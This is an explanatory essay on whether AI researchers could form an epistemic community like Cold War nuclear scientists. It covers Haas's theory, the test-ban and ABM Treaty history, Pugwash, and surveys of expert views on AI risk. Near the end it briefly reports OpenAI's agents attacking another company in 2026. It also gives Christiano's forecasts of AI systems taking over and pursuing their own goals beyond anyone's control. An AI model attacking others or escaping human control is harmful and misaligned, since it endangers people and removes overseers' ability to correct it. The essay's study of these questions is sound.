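# Whether AI researchers could form an epistemic community like Cold War nuclear scientists

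## What is an epistemic community, and what background does the comparison need?

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim, and whose knowledge governments need. In arms control, the standard example is the physicists and strategists who advised the American and Soviet governments on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Political leaders needed answers to questions they could not judge alone, such as whether a missile defence would work or whether instruments far away could detect a secret nuclear test. AI now puts governments in a similar position, because a minister cannot tell what an AI model will do by looking at it and has to rely on people who study such systems.

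Technical authority and political access are easily confused kinds of influence, but a scientist can have either without the other. Technical authority is the standing that leads governments to accept a group's factual judgement on a technical question, even when it is unwelcome. Political access is regular contact with the people who decide policy.

The term already appears in writing on AI policy. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) lists a global epistemic community "concerned with human survival" among the groups that must shape the technology, alongside governments, AI firms and security experts. In the academic theory, however, a group needs much more than a shared concern to count as an epistemic community.

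### Haas's definition

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) credits the sociologist Burkart Holzner with first using the term "epistemic community" in 1968. The political scientist Ernst Haas brought the idea into international relations. Scholars now cite the definition by his son, Peter Haas, whose *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization* (1992) describes an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority over the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. Members may come from different disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they must share four things.

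The table illustrates each with two cases from the same special issue. The nuclear examples draw on Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992). The others draw on Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which studies the scientists who pressed for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that damage the ozone layer.

| What members share | Nuclear arms control | Ozone layer |
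|---|---|---|
| Principled beliefs: values that give them a reason to act | The main purpose of armed forces is now to avert war | The ozone layer deserves protection, for the sake of health and the environment |
| Causal beliefs: an account of what leads to what | No feasible defence would protect the population in an all-out nuclear war | Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in the stratosphere |
| Notions of validity: agreed ways to weigh evidence | Game theory, and quantitative studies of how vulnerable bombers and missiles are | Models of atmospheric chemistry, together with measurements |
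| A policy enterprise: a practical problem to which they apply their skill | Negotiated limits on weapons, including missile defences | Limits on the production and use of CFCs |

Notions of validity are the least obvious of the four. Haas means the members' own criteria for what counts as good evidence, which he doubts outsiders could always identify or apply. The ozone case shows why sharing these criteria can matter. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes occur in the stratosphere. Most models used about 150 of these or fewer to project ozone concentrations a hundred years ahead, and the results were very sensitive to the inputs. The projected effects on public health were 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. Ministers could not have judged a dispute over such models, so if the modellers had disagreed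 about method, politicians could have picked whichever projection they preferred.

Agreement of this kind gives a group influence, but Haas is explicit that epistemic communities supply consensual knowledge and do not necessarily produce truth. He expects errors to shrink over time as experts test one another's claims, though this helps less when a government must act soon.

Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 articles, chapters and books that cited Haas's introduction, but reports that researchers rarely identify a community by the four shared elements that define it. More often they use the term as a metaphor for any experts who give policy advice. AI researchers already fit that looser usage, so adopting it would leave little to test in the comparison with nuclear scientists.

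### From uncertainty to policy

Haas's account of how experts gain influence begins with uncertainty. A government's success may depend on what other states do, or its actions may have several consequences that officials can only partly estimate. Officials do not always notice how little they understand, so they often seek help only after a crisis. Sometimes the experts' own findings provide the shock, as when British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica in 1985.

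Uncertainty then leads officials to seek advice on how a process works and what would probably follow from each course of action. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions are not enough. Uncertainty also makes ordinary political calculation harder, because leaders who cannot tell who will gain or lose from a policy cannot easily tell who their allies are.

Experts who meet this demand also frame the problem. By explaining causes and effects, they can change what a government thinks its interests are. They can also rule out options by showing that they would not work. Haas draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that organisations usually settle for a satisfactory option without examining every alternative. If officials consider only a few options, the people who list them have a great deal of power, even though someone else makes the final decision.

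The influence of a single briefing soon fades. Experts gain lasting influence by holding posts in government and international organisations, such as seats on advisory and regulatory bodies or jobs in ministries and secretariats. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, shows that such a network can include both scientists and officials. It lists researchers at NASA and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, along with two senior US State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick.

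*Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) describes the last step as diffusion, in which these communities serve as channels for spreading new policies between countries. Ideas may pass directly between colleagues through conferences, journals and joint research. Alternatively, one government may adopt the ideas and persuade another. On Adler's account, American ideas about arms control reached the Soviet Union this way and shaped the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In the ozone case, the experts influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, and so changed the circumstances in which every other government and firm had to decide.

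This process can fail at any step. Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states limits how far experts' preferences become policy. He also notes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into rival camps, politics tends to decide the outcome.

### Professions, interest groups and campaigns

Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups that bring knowledge to governments by asking whether their members share principles and whether they share beliefs about causes. Members of a profession, such as economists, typically share training and beliefs about causes, but not principles. Keynesian economists may form an epistemic community within that profession, because they agree both on how an economy works and on what governments should do about it. Members of interest groups and social movements share principles but don't need a shared theory of the problem.

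M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, in the same special issue, covers three such groups in a single dispute. The cetologists, scientists who study whales, formed the epistemic community. The managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists ran a campaign. All three had views on how many whales people should kill and could cite facts.

Cross distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups by motive. Companies act from self-interest, lobbies from a fixed agenda and advocacy networks from shared ideals, whereas the policy goals of an epistemic community must follow from its expert knowledge. If its audience comes to suspect another motive, the group loses authority. Motives are hard to check from outside. An AI researcher may belong to a profession, own shares in an AI company and sign a campaigning letter, and an official who hears this person's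 advice has to guess which of those roles shaped it.

Conduct is a better test than motive for telling an epistemic community from an interest group. Haas holds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. Dunlop likewise stresses that such a group would withhold its advice if it could not settle a serious challenge internally. An interest group has no reason to withdraw in these cases, because its aim does not depend on the evidence.

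### Do leaders simply choose the experts who suit them?

Sceptics of the whole theory argue that politicians decide what they want and then find experts to recommend it. The experts may be sincere and well qualified, but on this view their advice doesn't explain the policy, since politicians who wanted a different policy would have chosen different advisers.

Dunlop distinguishes communities that form independently among researchers from "governmental" ones, which decision-makers assemble to justify a policy they have already chosen. One of her examples of the governmental kind is the Delors Committee, which worked out the technical means for a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted. Her own research on growth hormones in farming poses an even bigger problem for the theory, because expert communities in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same scientific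 evidence differently, and their advice served to justify different policies. Two rival governments could likewise use expert advice on AI risk to justify different policies.

Haas concedes that leaders sometimes consult experts to legitimise a decision, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. But under real uncertainty, leaders often do not know which policies would serve their interests, so they cannot choose advisers to suit those interests. Experts recruited for political cover may also steer policy towards goals the leader did not have in mind, and their influence may outlast the crisis that brought them in. As examples of experts who resisted pressure, Haas cites atmospheric scientists employed by industry who kept to their scientific beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs, and C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but resisted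 political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds.

Adler instead makes selection part of the theory. Governments choose among competing ideas, and the chosen ideas survive and spread. Experts still matter on this view because they produce the ideas that governments choose from.

These replies are strongest early on, before leaders have committed money and reputation to a policy. They weaken later, because a government with a settled interest knows which advice it wants. Haas's proposed method at least allows a check in each case, by comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, comparing policy before and after the community appeared, and asking what leaders would otherwise have done. Episodes in which experts gave a government a judgement it did not want help most in judging their technical authority.

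### Test limits, AI companies and two kinds of talks

Much of the nuclear comparison concerns test bans, agreements that forbid or limit nuclear explosions. Four dates give the outline:

- **1958.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began an informal moratorium on testing, which lasted until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961.
- **1963.** The same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left underground tests legal.
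- **1974.** The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on stronger verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust its word.
- **1996.** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature. It is still not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

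The designers of Cold War nuclear weapons worked for the state, in laboratories such as Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States and Arzamas-16 in the Soviet Union. Frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, come mainly from companies. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, where Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. They are some months behind the American leaders. For many of their models, they publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so others can download and run them.

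Experts from rival countries can meet officially or unofficially. In official talks, which diplomats call Track I, participants represent their governments. In unofficial talks, or Track II, experts and former officials do not speak for their governments, although they may report back to them. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957, were unofficial. The 1958 Conference of Experts in Geneva was official, even though many of the delegates were scientists, because governments had sent them. Participants in unofficial talks can try out proposals that no official delegation would risk making, but they cannot commit a state to them.

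## How did nuclear scientists gain influence over Cold War governments?

The scientists who built the atomic bomb did not automatically get a say in what governments did with it. In the summer of 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, then second only to Einstein in fame, met both Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. He wanted them to approach the Soviet Union about the bomb before an arms race began, and suggested that scientists from different countries could make the first contact. Roosevelt showed interest, but Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined", as the physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024).

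A year later a group at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, argued against using it on Japanese cities and proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the new United Nations instead. The committee that received their report asked four senior physicists only whether any demonstration could do as much to make Japan surrender as an attack on its cities, and they said no. The committee did not ask them what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, which was the danger the Chicago group had raised.

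Younger scientists had more success in Congress. In late 1945 they opened a small volunteer office in Washington and campaigned against a bill they feared would put even academic nuclear research under military secrecy. Congress chose a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. But public interest faded and the scientists went back to their research. After Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to passing bomb designs to Moscow, scientists who favoured agreements with the Soviet Union came under heavy surveillance, and J. Robert Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser ended in 1954.

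These scientists had fame, some meetings with heads of government and, in Bohr's case, a correct forecast. They lacked two things that came in the late 1950s: a policy that a government could adopt while keeping its weapons, and permanent seats near the people who made decisions.

### From an idea to the ABM Treaty

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler argues that the change happened in three steps. American experts developed the idea of arms control. The US government then chose it as a basis for negotiation. Finally, the idea spread to the Soviet Union and took legal form in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against incoming missiles.

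Arms control began as a rival to disarmament. Its advocates assumed that both superpowers would keep nuclear weapons, and asked what would make either side less likely to fire them. They concluded that it depended on whether a country's weapons could survive an attack. A government can wait if it could still retaliate after a first strike, but has a reason to launch early if it expects to lose its missiles. By this reasoning, defending one side's cities against missiles is dangerous because it could block the other side's retaliation, which pushes that side to build more missiles. Adler notes that most senior American officers found the theory odd, since it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps leave Soviet forces untargeted and its own cities undefended.

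The theory came from people in several fields. At the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force, the logician Albert Wohlstetter studied how many bombers and missiles would survive a Soviet attack. The economist Thomas Schelling contributed ideas about bargaining, and physicists contributed knowledge of warheads and radar. Most of the theory dates from 1958 to 1960, and it quickly found readers. A 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus* had such an impact that an enlarged edition followed within months and sold out its printing of 20,000 copies.

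Adler describes these people as a coalition of factions with common rivals, not a single school. Some rivals believed that a country could fight and win a nuclear war, a view William Borden had set out as early as 1946. Others wanted abolition or world government. Several scientists inside the coalition would themselves have preferred disarmament, but backed arms control as a temporary measure. So a group can influence policy without agreeing on the final goal of that policy, if its members agree on a few causal claims and on the next step.

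Those causal claims were hard to test. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations of one came from models, and Adler puts "scientific" in inverted commas when he describes them. Nobody could measure how nervous a missile shield would make a Soviet leader in the way physicists could measure a warhead's yield.

Officials took up the idea gradually. From August 1958 the president's science adviser sat with the secretaries of state and defence, the CIA director and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission on the Committee of Principals, which coordinated arms control policy. Under John F. Kennedy, RAND analysts moved into the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, came to describe the arms race in the theorists' terms, as an "action-reaction phenomenon". Even then, officials did not always follow the theory. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson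 decided to deploy a missile defence against the advice of his science advisers, while his Republican rival, Richard Nixon, claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead.

The spread of arms control ideas to Moscow is the hardest step to document. In the early 1960s, RAND specialists who read Soviet military writing found no interest in American-style arms control. In early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann took a paper on missile defence and the arms race to a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. From 1965, the Harvard chemist Paul Doty ran a smaller Soviet–American study group with Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The group met for ten years. Soviet articles on possible changes in military doctrine began to appear at about the same time.

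In 1967, Johnson and McNamara proposed limits on missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who would not accept that a defensive weapon could be the problem. Five years later, his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A 1974 protocol to the treaty limited each side to a single site with up to 100 interceptors.

### From wartime laboratories to the White House

American advisers usually rose to their positions through war work. Adler highlights the laboratories of the Manhattan Project and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar, and notes that experience there still helped scientists become advisers decades later. After the war, the armed services kept gathering scientists for intensive "summer studies". One of these, Project Charles, recruited twenty or more physicists from MIT to work on air defence.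 They reported that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly. Officials therefore knew these scientists as people who had helped arm the country, which made them harder to dismiss when they later advised restraint.

Secret studies also changed the advisers' own beliefs. In 1957 the MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner was staff director of the Gaither study, which examined how the country could protect itself in a nuclear war. Wiesner, who had seen the classified figures, later wrote that the study's conclusions convinced him it "was not really feasible to protect the American people", as many outsiders had already guessed.

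In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Dwight Eisenhower responded by creating the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in the White House. He made James Killian, the president of MIT, his full-time science adviser. The committee's first eighteen members included the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, Wiesner, and Herbert York, the first director of Livermore. The committee reported to the president, so its members could contradict the Pentagon or the Atomic Energy Commission without permission from either. Eisenhower was also receptive to their advice. He thought a nuclear war could not be fought, because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

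This kind of political access lasted only as long as the president wanted it. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some current and former members had publicly opposed his projects. *In Sputnik's Shadow*, a history of the committee, covers it from the test-ban debate to "the politics of technological dissent under Nixon".

### Pugwash

While PSAC gave American scientists a route to their own president, the Pugwash conferences gave them a regular way to meet Soviet colleagues. The conferences grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote and Albert Einstein endorsed shortly before his death in 1955. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them had died. The manifesto called on scientists to meet, and in July 1957 twenty-two of them gathered at the industrialist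 Cyrus Eaton's estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia.

The Pugwash Conference's *Statement of International Meeting* (1957) has twenty signatories from ten countries, most of them physicists. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds in 1944, signed for Britain and ran the organisation until 1973. The Soviet signatories included Alexander Topchiev, a senior official of the Academy of Sciences. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan came from China. Doty attended the meeting eight years before he began his own group with Soviet scientists.

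*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes Pugwash as openly elitist. A small Continuing Committee chose whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation, and one invitation did not guarantee another. It sought Western scientists from both the left and the right, where possible with government ties, who could quietly pass ideas on when they returned home. Scientists from communist countries came in official delegations, which gave them more direct access to their governments but raised the question of whom they spoke for.

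The Pugwash conferences also spread ideas in print. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, report that the committee sent proceedings and a newsletter free to participants, heads of state and other interested people, about 850 copies in all. Discussions stayed private, but each conference published a statement of its main findings. By 1962, when 175 delegates met in London, 25 countries had taken part. In 1967 Rotblat called Pugwash a channel for airing ideas "before they were taken up officially".

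The scientists wanted their conferences tied to the authority of science and kept separate from the other gatherings of intellectuals that Eaton hosted at Pugwash, such as one on education in 1956, according to *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*. They claimed that their training gave them a common language and let them set national loyalties aside for a few days. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, because delegates constantly postured along national lines, but they think the project could not have worked without them. The myths gave scientists from hostile countries a reason to meet. Western critics still suspected that the conferences were a communist front, and the committee broke with Eaton when Americans came to see his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet.

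Kraft and colleagues doubt that Pugwash was itself an epistemic community in Haas's sense, and think it was more like an international non-governmental organisation. Adler calls it a "switchboard", which fits the evidence better. National groups of experts made contact through Pugwash, but the beliefs that mattered for the ABM Treaty had formed mainly in American institutions.

### Teller, Bethe and the test ban

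Nuclear scientists were bitterly divided over whether to stop testing. Edward Teller, who had done much to invent the hydrogen bomb and had helped found the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952, wanted to continue. He argued that further tests would produce better weapons, including "clean" bombs with little fallout, and that the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban. Hans Bethe thought a monitored ban would serve American security. Both men were insiders who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe had led its theoretical division and had also contributed to the hydrogen bomb.

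In *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, Benjamin Greene concludes from government archives and private papers that President Eisenhower strongly wanted a test ban, but that his early advisers kept resisting it. The most important of them were Teller and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In *Captive of a Scientific‐Technological Elite*, Greene (2015) argues that an elite inside the administration held the president back by monopolising the technical conclusions.

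Eisenhower's advisers obstructed his preference, which counts against the view that leaders simply pick experts who tell them what they want to hear. The advisers' technical authority also worked against an agreement in this case, so such authority does not always favour restraint.

After 1957 Eisenhower heard from different scientists. In 1958 a panel under Bethe judged that a network of stations could detect all but the smaller Soviet explosions, and the President's Science Advisory Committee advised that a ban would on balance favour the United States. Western and Soviet delegates then discussed detection at the Conference of Experts in Geneva, and the testing moratorium began that autumn. This partly supports the sceptic, because the president acted once he had advisers who agreed with him. But he still needed those advisers, because he could not answer Teller's claim that the Soviet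 Union could cheat just by wanting a ban.

The scientists' influence survived the split partly because both camps worked with the same physics. In 1959 Albert Latter of RAND calculated that an explosion in a large underground cavity would send out much weaker seismic waves, which would make it easier to cheat on a test ban. This weakened Bethe's case for a ban, but he checked the result, accepted it, and explained it to Soviet scientists in Geneva himself. Haas's test of an epistemic community is whether its members back down when the evidence contradicts them. Bethe came close to meeting it, conceding the technical point but continuing to support a ban.

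Politicians also avoided a question that the scientists could not settle, which was how well instruments could detect small underground explosions. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so nobody had to agree on the answer. It dealt with the fallout that had alarmed the public and let the weapons laboratories continue their work. Teller still testified against it, but York and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The division among scientists did delay a ban on all tests until 1996.

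Scientists were much less evenly split on missile defence. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported the ABM system, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defence were against it. This was his estimate of the opposing side, not a survey result, but it fits the fact that scientists got further in opposing missile defence, on which they largely agreed, than in seeking a complete test ban.

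### Would leaders have signed the same treaties anyway?

A sceptic can explain both treaties without giving scientists much credit. Before the 1963 treaty, fallout had made testing unpopular around the world. Volunteers in St Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, and laboratory analysis found easily measurable strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. Then the Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments. In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev had dismissed the physicist Andrei Sakharov's case against most of the planned Soviet high-yield tests, but two years later he signed the treaty, which ended such tests in the atmosphere. The political situation had changed much more in those two years than the scientific advice had.

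Scientists were partly responsible for the public pressure, however. People cannot see or feel strontium-90 in a child's tooth, and they learned of the danger from researchers who contradicted official assurances. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies gathered the signatures of 11,000 scientists against atmospheric testing. This influence came through voters and depended little on seats on committees. The Senate subpoenaed Pauling and questioned him about communist backing.

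Adler himself lists other Soviet motives for the ABM Treaty. Moscow feared America's technological lead and saw that missiles with several warheads were coming. It also wanted to make its new parity with the United States permanent, improve relations with the West and save money for the civilian economy. These motives explain well why Soviet leaders wanted some agreement on strategic weapons, but less well why the agreement limited defences, which Kosygin had defended in 1967. The fear of American technology best explains that limit, since a government that expects to lose a race in missile defence has good reason to end it, whether or not it thinks defences are destabilising.

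Von Hippel credits the scientists with part of the Soviet change of mind. His best evidence is a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Soviet Academy, in which he attributed the treaty and other agreements to the informal talks. But Millionshchikov had led the Soviet side of those talks, so he was judging his own work, and von Hippel, a physicist, himself took part in similar contacts in the 1980s. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied how foreign ideas gained attention in the Soviet system, also found that Pugwash played a role in preparing the treaty. Kraft and colleagues say more cautiously that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly. Many of the records that could settle the matter remain classified.

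The historians have a better reply in the American case. Protest did matter there. The Pentagon planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of cities such as Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and residents objected to living next to warheads 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But if local fear had been the only cause, the opposition should have died down when Nixon moved the interceptors away from the cities in 1969.

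Opposition to the missile defence system grew. Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin, both senior government advisers, had published an article in *Scientific American* on how decoys and other countermeasures could confuse or blind the system's radars. That objection applied wherever the interceptors were placed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called scientists as well as Pentagon officials to testify, and opinion in Congress shifted. Adler quotes an analyst who thought the scientists were effective partly because they separated questions that science could answer from those that needed political judgement. The system survived in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Von Hippel argues that the administration then decided to use the system as a bargaining chip with Moscow.

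Without the scientists, the superpowers would probably still have signed some kind of agreement in the early 1970s, but they would have been much less likely to choose to leave their cities almost undefended. Neither voters nor generals were asking for that, and it made sense only to people who accepted the experts' account of what causes nuclear war.

### Five resources behind their authority

Bohr's failure in 1944 and the successes of the next three decades suggest what scientists need before governments will take their judgement seriously. Five resources can serve as the standard for comparing other experts with them:

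- **Inside knowledge.** The leading advisers had built the weapons or held clearances to study them. A general could not tell Bethe that he did not understand warheads.
- **Shared physics.** Opponents in Washington, and scientists in Washington and Moscow, accepted the same equations, so a calculation could force someone to concede a point. They had no such common ground on strategy.
- **A means of measurement.** Seismometers and air samples gave each government evidence of what the other had exploded. Negotiators made least progress on small underground tests, where the instruments were weakest.
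- **Patrons in office.** Eisenhower gave scientists a committee in the White House, and McNamara gave strategists jobs in the Pentagon. Even the best-informed advisers could do little inside a government whose leader had stopped listening.
- **Counterparts abroad.** The Americans needed Soviet colleagues who could follow the argument and who had a hearing at home. Millionshchikov was useful to Doty on both counts, as a scientist and as vice-president of the Academy.

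## Do AI researchers agree enough to form an epistemic community?

Most AI researchers think developers should be responsible for what their systems do, but they disagree widely about whether future systems could escape human control, how soon that might happen, and what evidence would settle these questions. Edward Teller and Hans Bethe argued just as publicly for years over the nuclear test ban, but they could check each other's calculations, whereas AI researchers' main dispute is about systems that don't exist yet.

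### Three earlier verdicts

The most favourable verdict, in Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), predates the current models. Belfield studied campaigns that AI researchers and their allies ran between 2013 and 2019, mainly in the United States and Europe. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Belfield then applied five conditions under which, according to Mai'a Cross, experts are more likely to persuade governments.

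| Cross's condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met, though the sense of crisis may fade |
| The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them | Met, in both companies and governments |
| The policy field is coherent: it concerns technical systems, has respected numbers, and suits the norms of existing institutions | Mostly met, with data on bias and error rates but none on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons |
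| The experts act early, or while officials still treat the policy as a technical matter | Met, but the terms of debate will harden |
| The experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Met so far, but doubtful in future, especially on military work |

The sense of crisis has grown since then. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

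The early phase, however, is over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. Experts now have to argue about measures officials are already taking.

Unity among AI researchers has suffered most. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He said in an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Cross warned that experts lose authority once their audience suspects they have another motive, and LeCun, a leading member of the field, is encouraging that suspicion.

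Belfield's verdict also had a weakness from the start, because Cross's conditions help predict when an existing epistemic community will be persuasive but can't show that AI researchers form one. Belfield asserts that they share causal beliefs and standards of evidence but offers little support. His "AI community" includes campaigners and non-profit staff, whom Haas would separate from experts. Belfield also attributes part of the community's success to the shortage of skilled staff, and a company may give way to engineers it cannot easily replace without accepting their technical judgement.

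Matthijs Maas (2019) asked what the control of nuclear weapons could teach people who want to control military AI. He concluded, among other things, that organised communities of experts can help start arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, places Maas among the writers who look to norms, openness and expert communities where states cannot formally verify an agreement. Maas's conclusion still makes sense for weapons, but the most prominent arguments of 2026 concern general-purpose models that companies build for everyone. Experts who agree about autonomous weapons may disagree completely about those models.

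Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. Hatz argues that the differences between the two technologies can make comparing them useful, by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a reply to critics, who often say the technologies are too different to compare. The history also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Other countries would probably reject an AI plan that froze one country's lead.

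Several works in Hatz's review object that AI lacks the worldwide agreement about risk that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. This is only partly right, because governments agreed after 1945 about what an atomic bomb could do to a city but, as the failure of the Baruch Plan shows, not about what to do about it. AI researchers do not yet agree even about what harm AI could do.

### What do researchers expect AI to cause?

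Shared beliefs about causes are the hardest part of Haas's definition for AI researchers to meet. The newest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its standing panel of AI experts, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For each of two scenarios, the institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the "rapid" one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

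| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel's risk estimates for both 2050 and 2100 are about five times as high if progress is rapid. Two researchers could agree completely about what very capable AI would do and still differ widely about the danger, because one expects such systems by 2030 and the other doesn't. These figures are medians, so they don't show how widely individual experts differ.

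The panel was much more willing to predict smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. So a government could expect broad expert support for preparing for serious accidents, even while experts disagree about the risk of far worse ones.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group a more open question. In June and July 2024 they sent survey invitations to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of those invited. Just over three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was only in English.

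No single worry dominated the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was named by 10.6 per cent of respondents, misuse by 9.9 per cent and misinformation by 8.8 per cent. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, and another 4 per cent named the problem of keeping AI under control.

In the same survey, respondents' present concerns varied with their expectations about the future. Some 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey did not define, is inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or control as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

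An older survey often appears to contradict this one. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, took part. In one version of its question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, the group asked what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers.

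The two results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Researchers outside the 3.4 per cent also take extinction seriously, and the 5 per cent is a probability, not the share of researchers who expect extinction. Together the surveys suggest that many researchers think a catastrophe is possible but few consider it their main worry. All three surveys closed before OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, so they cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

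### Facts, forecasts or values?

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and that nobody could stop them, any more than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A few days later, he put the risk for the following year alone at about 10 per cent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

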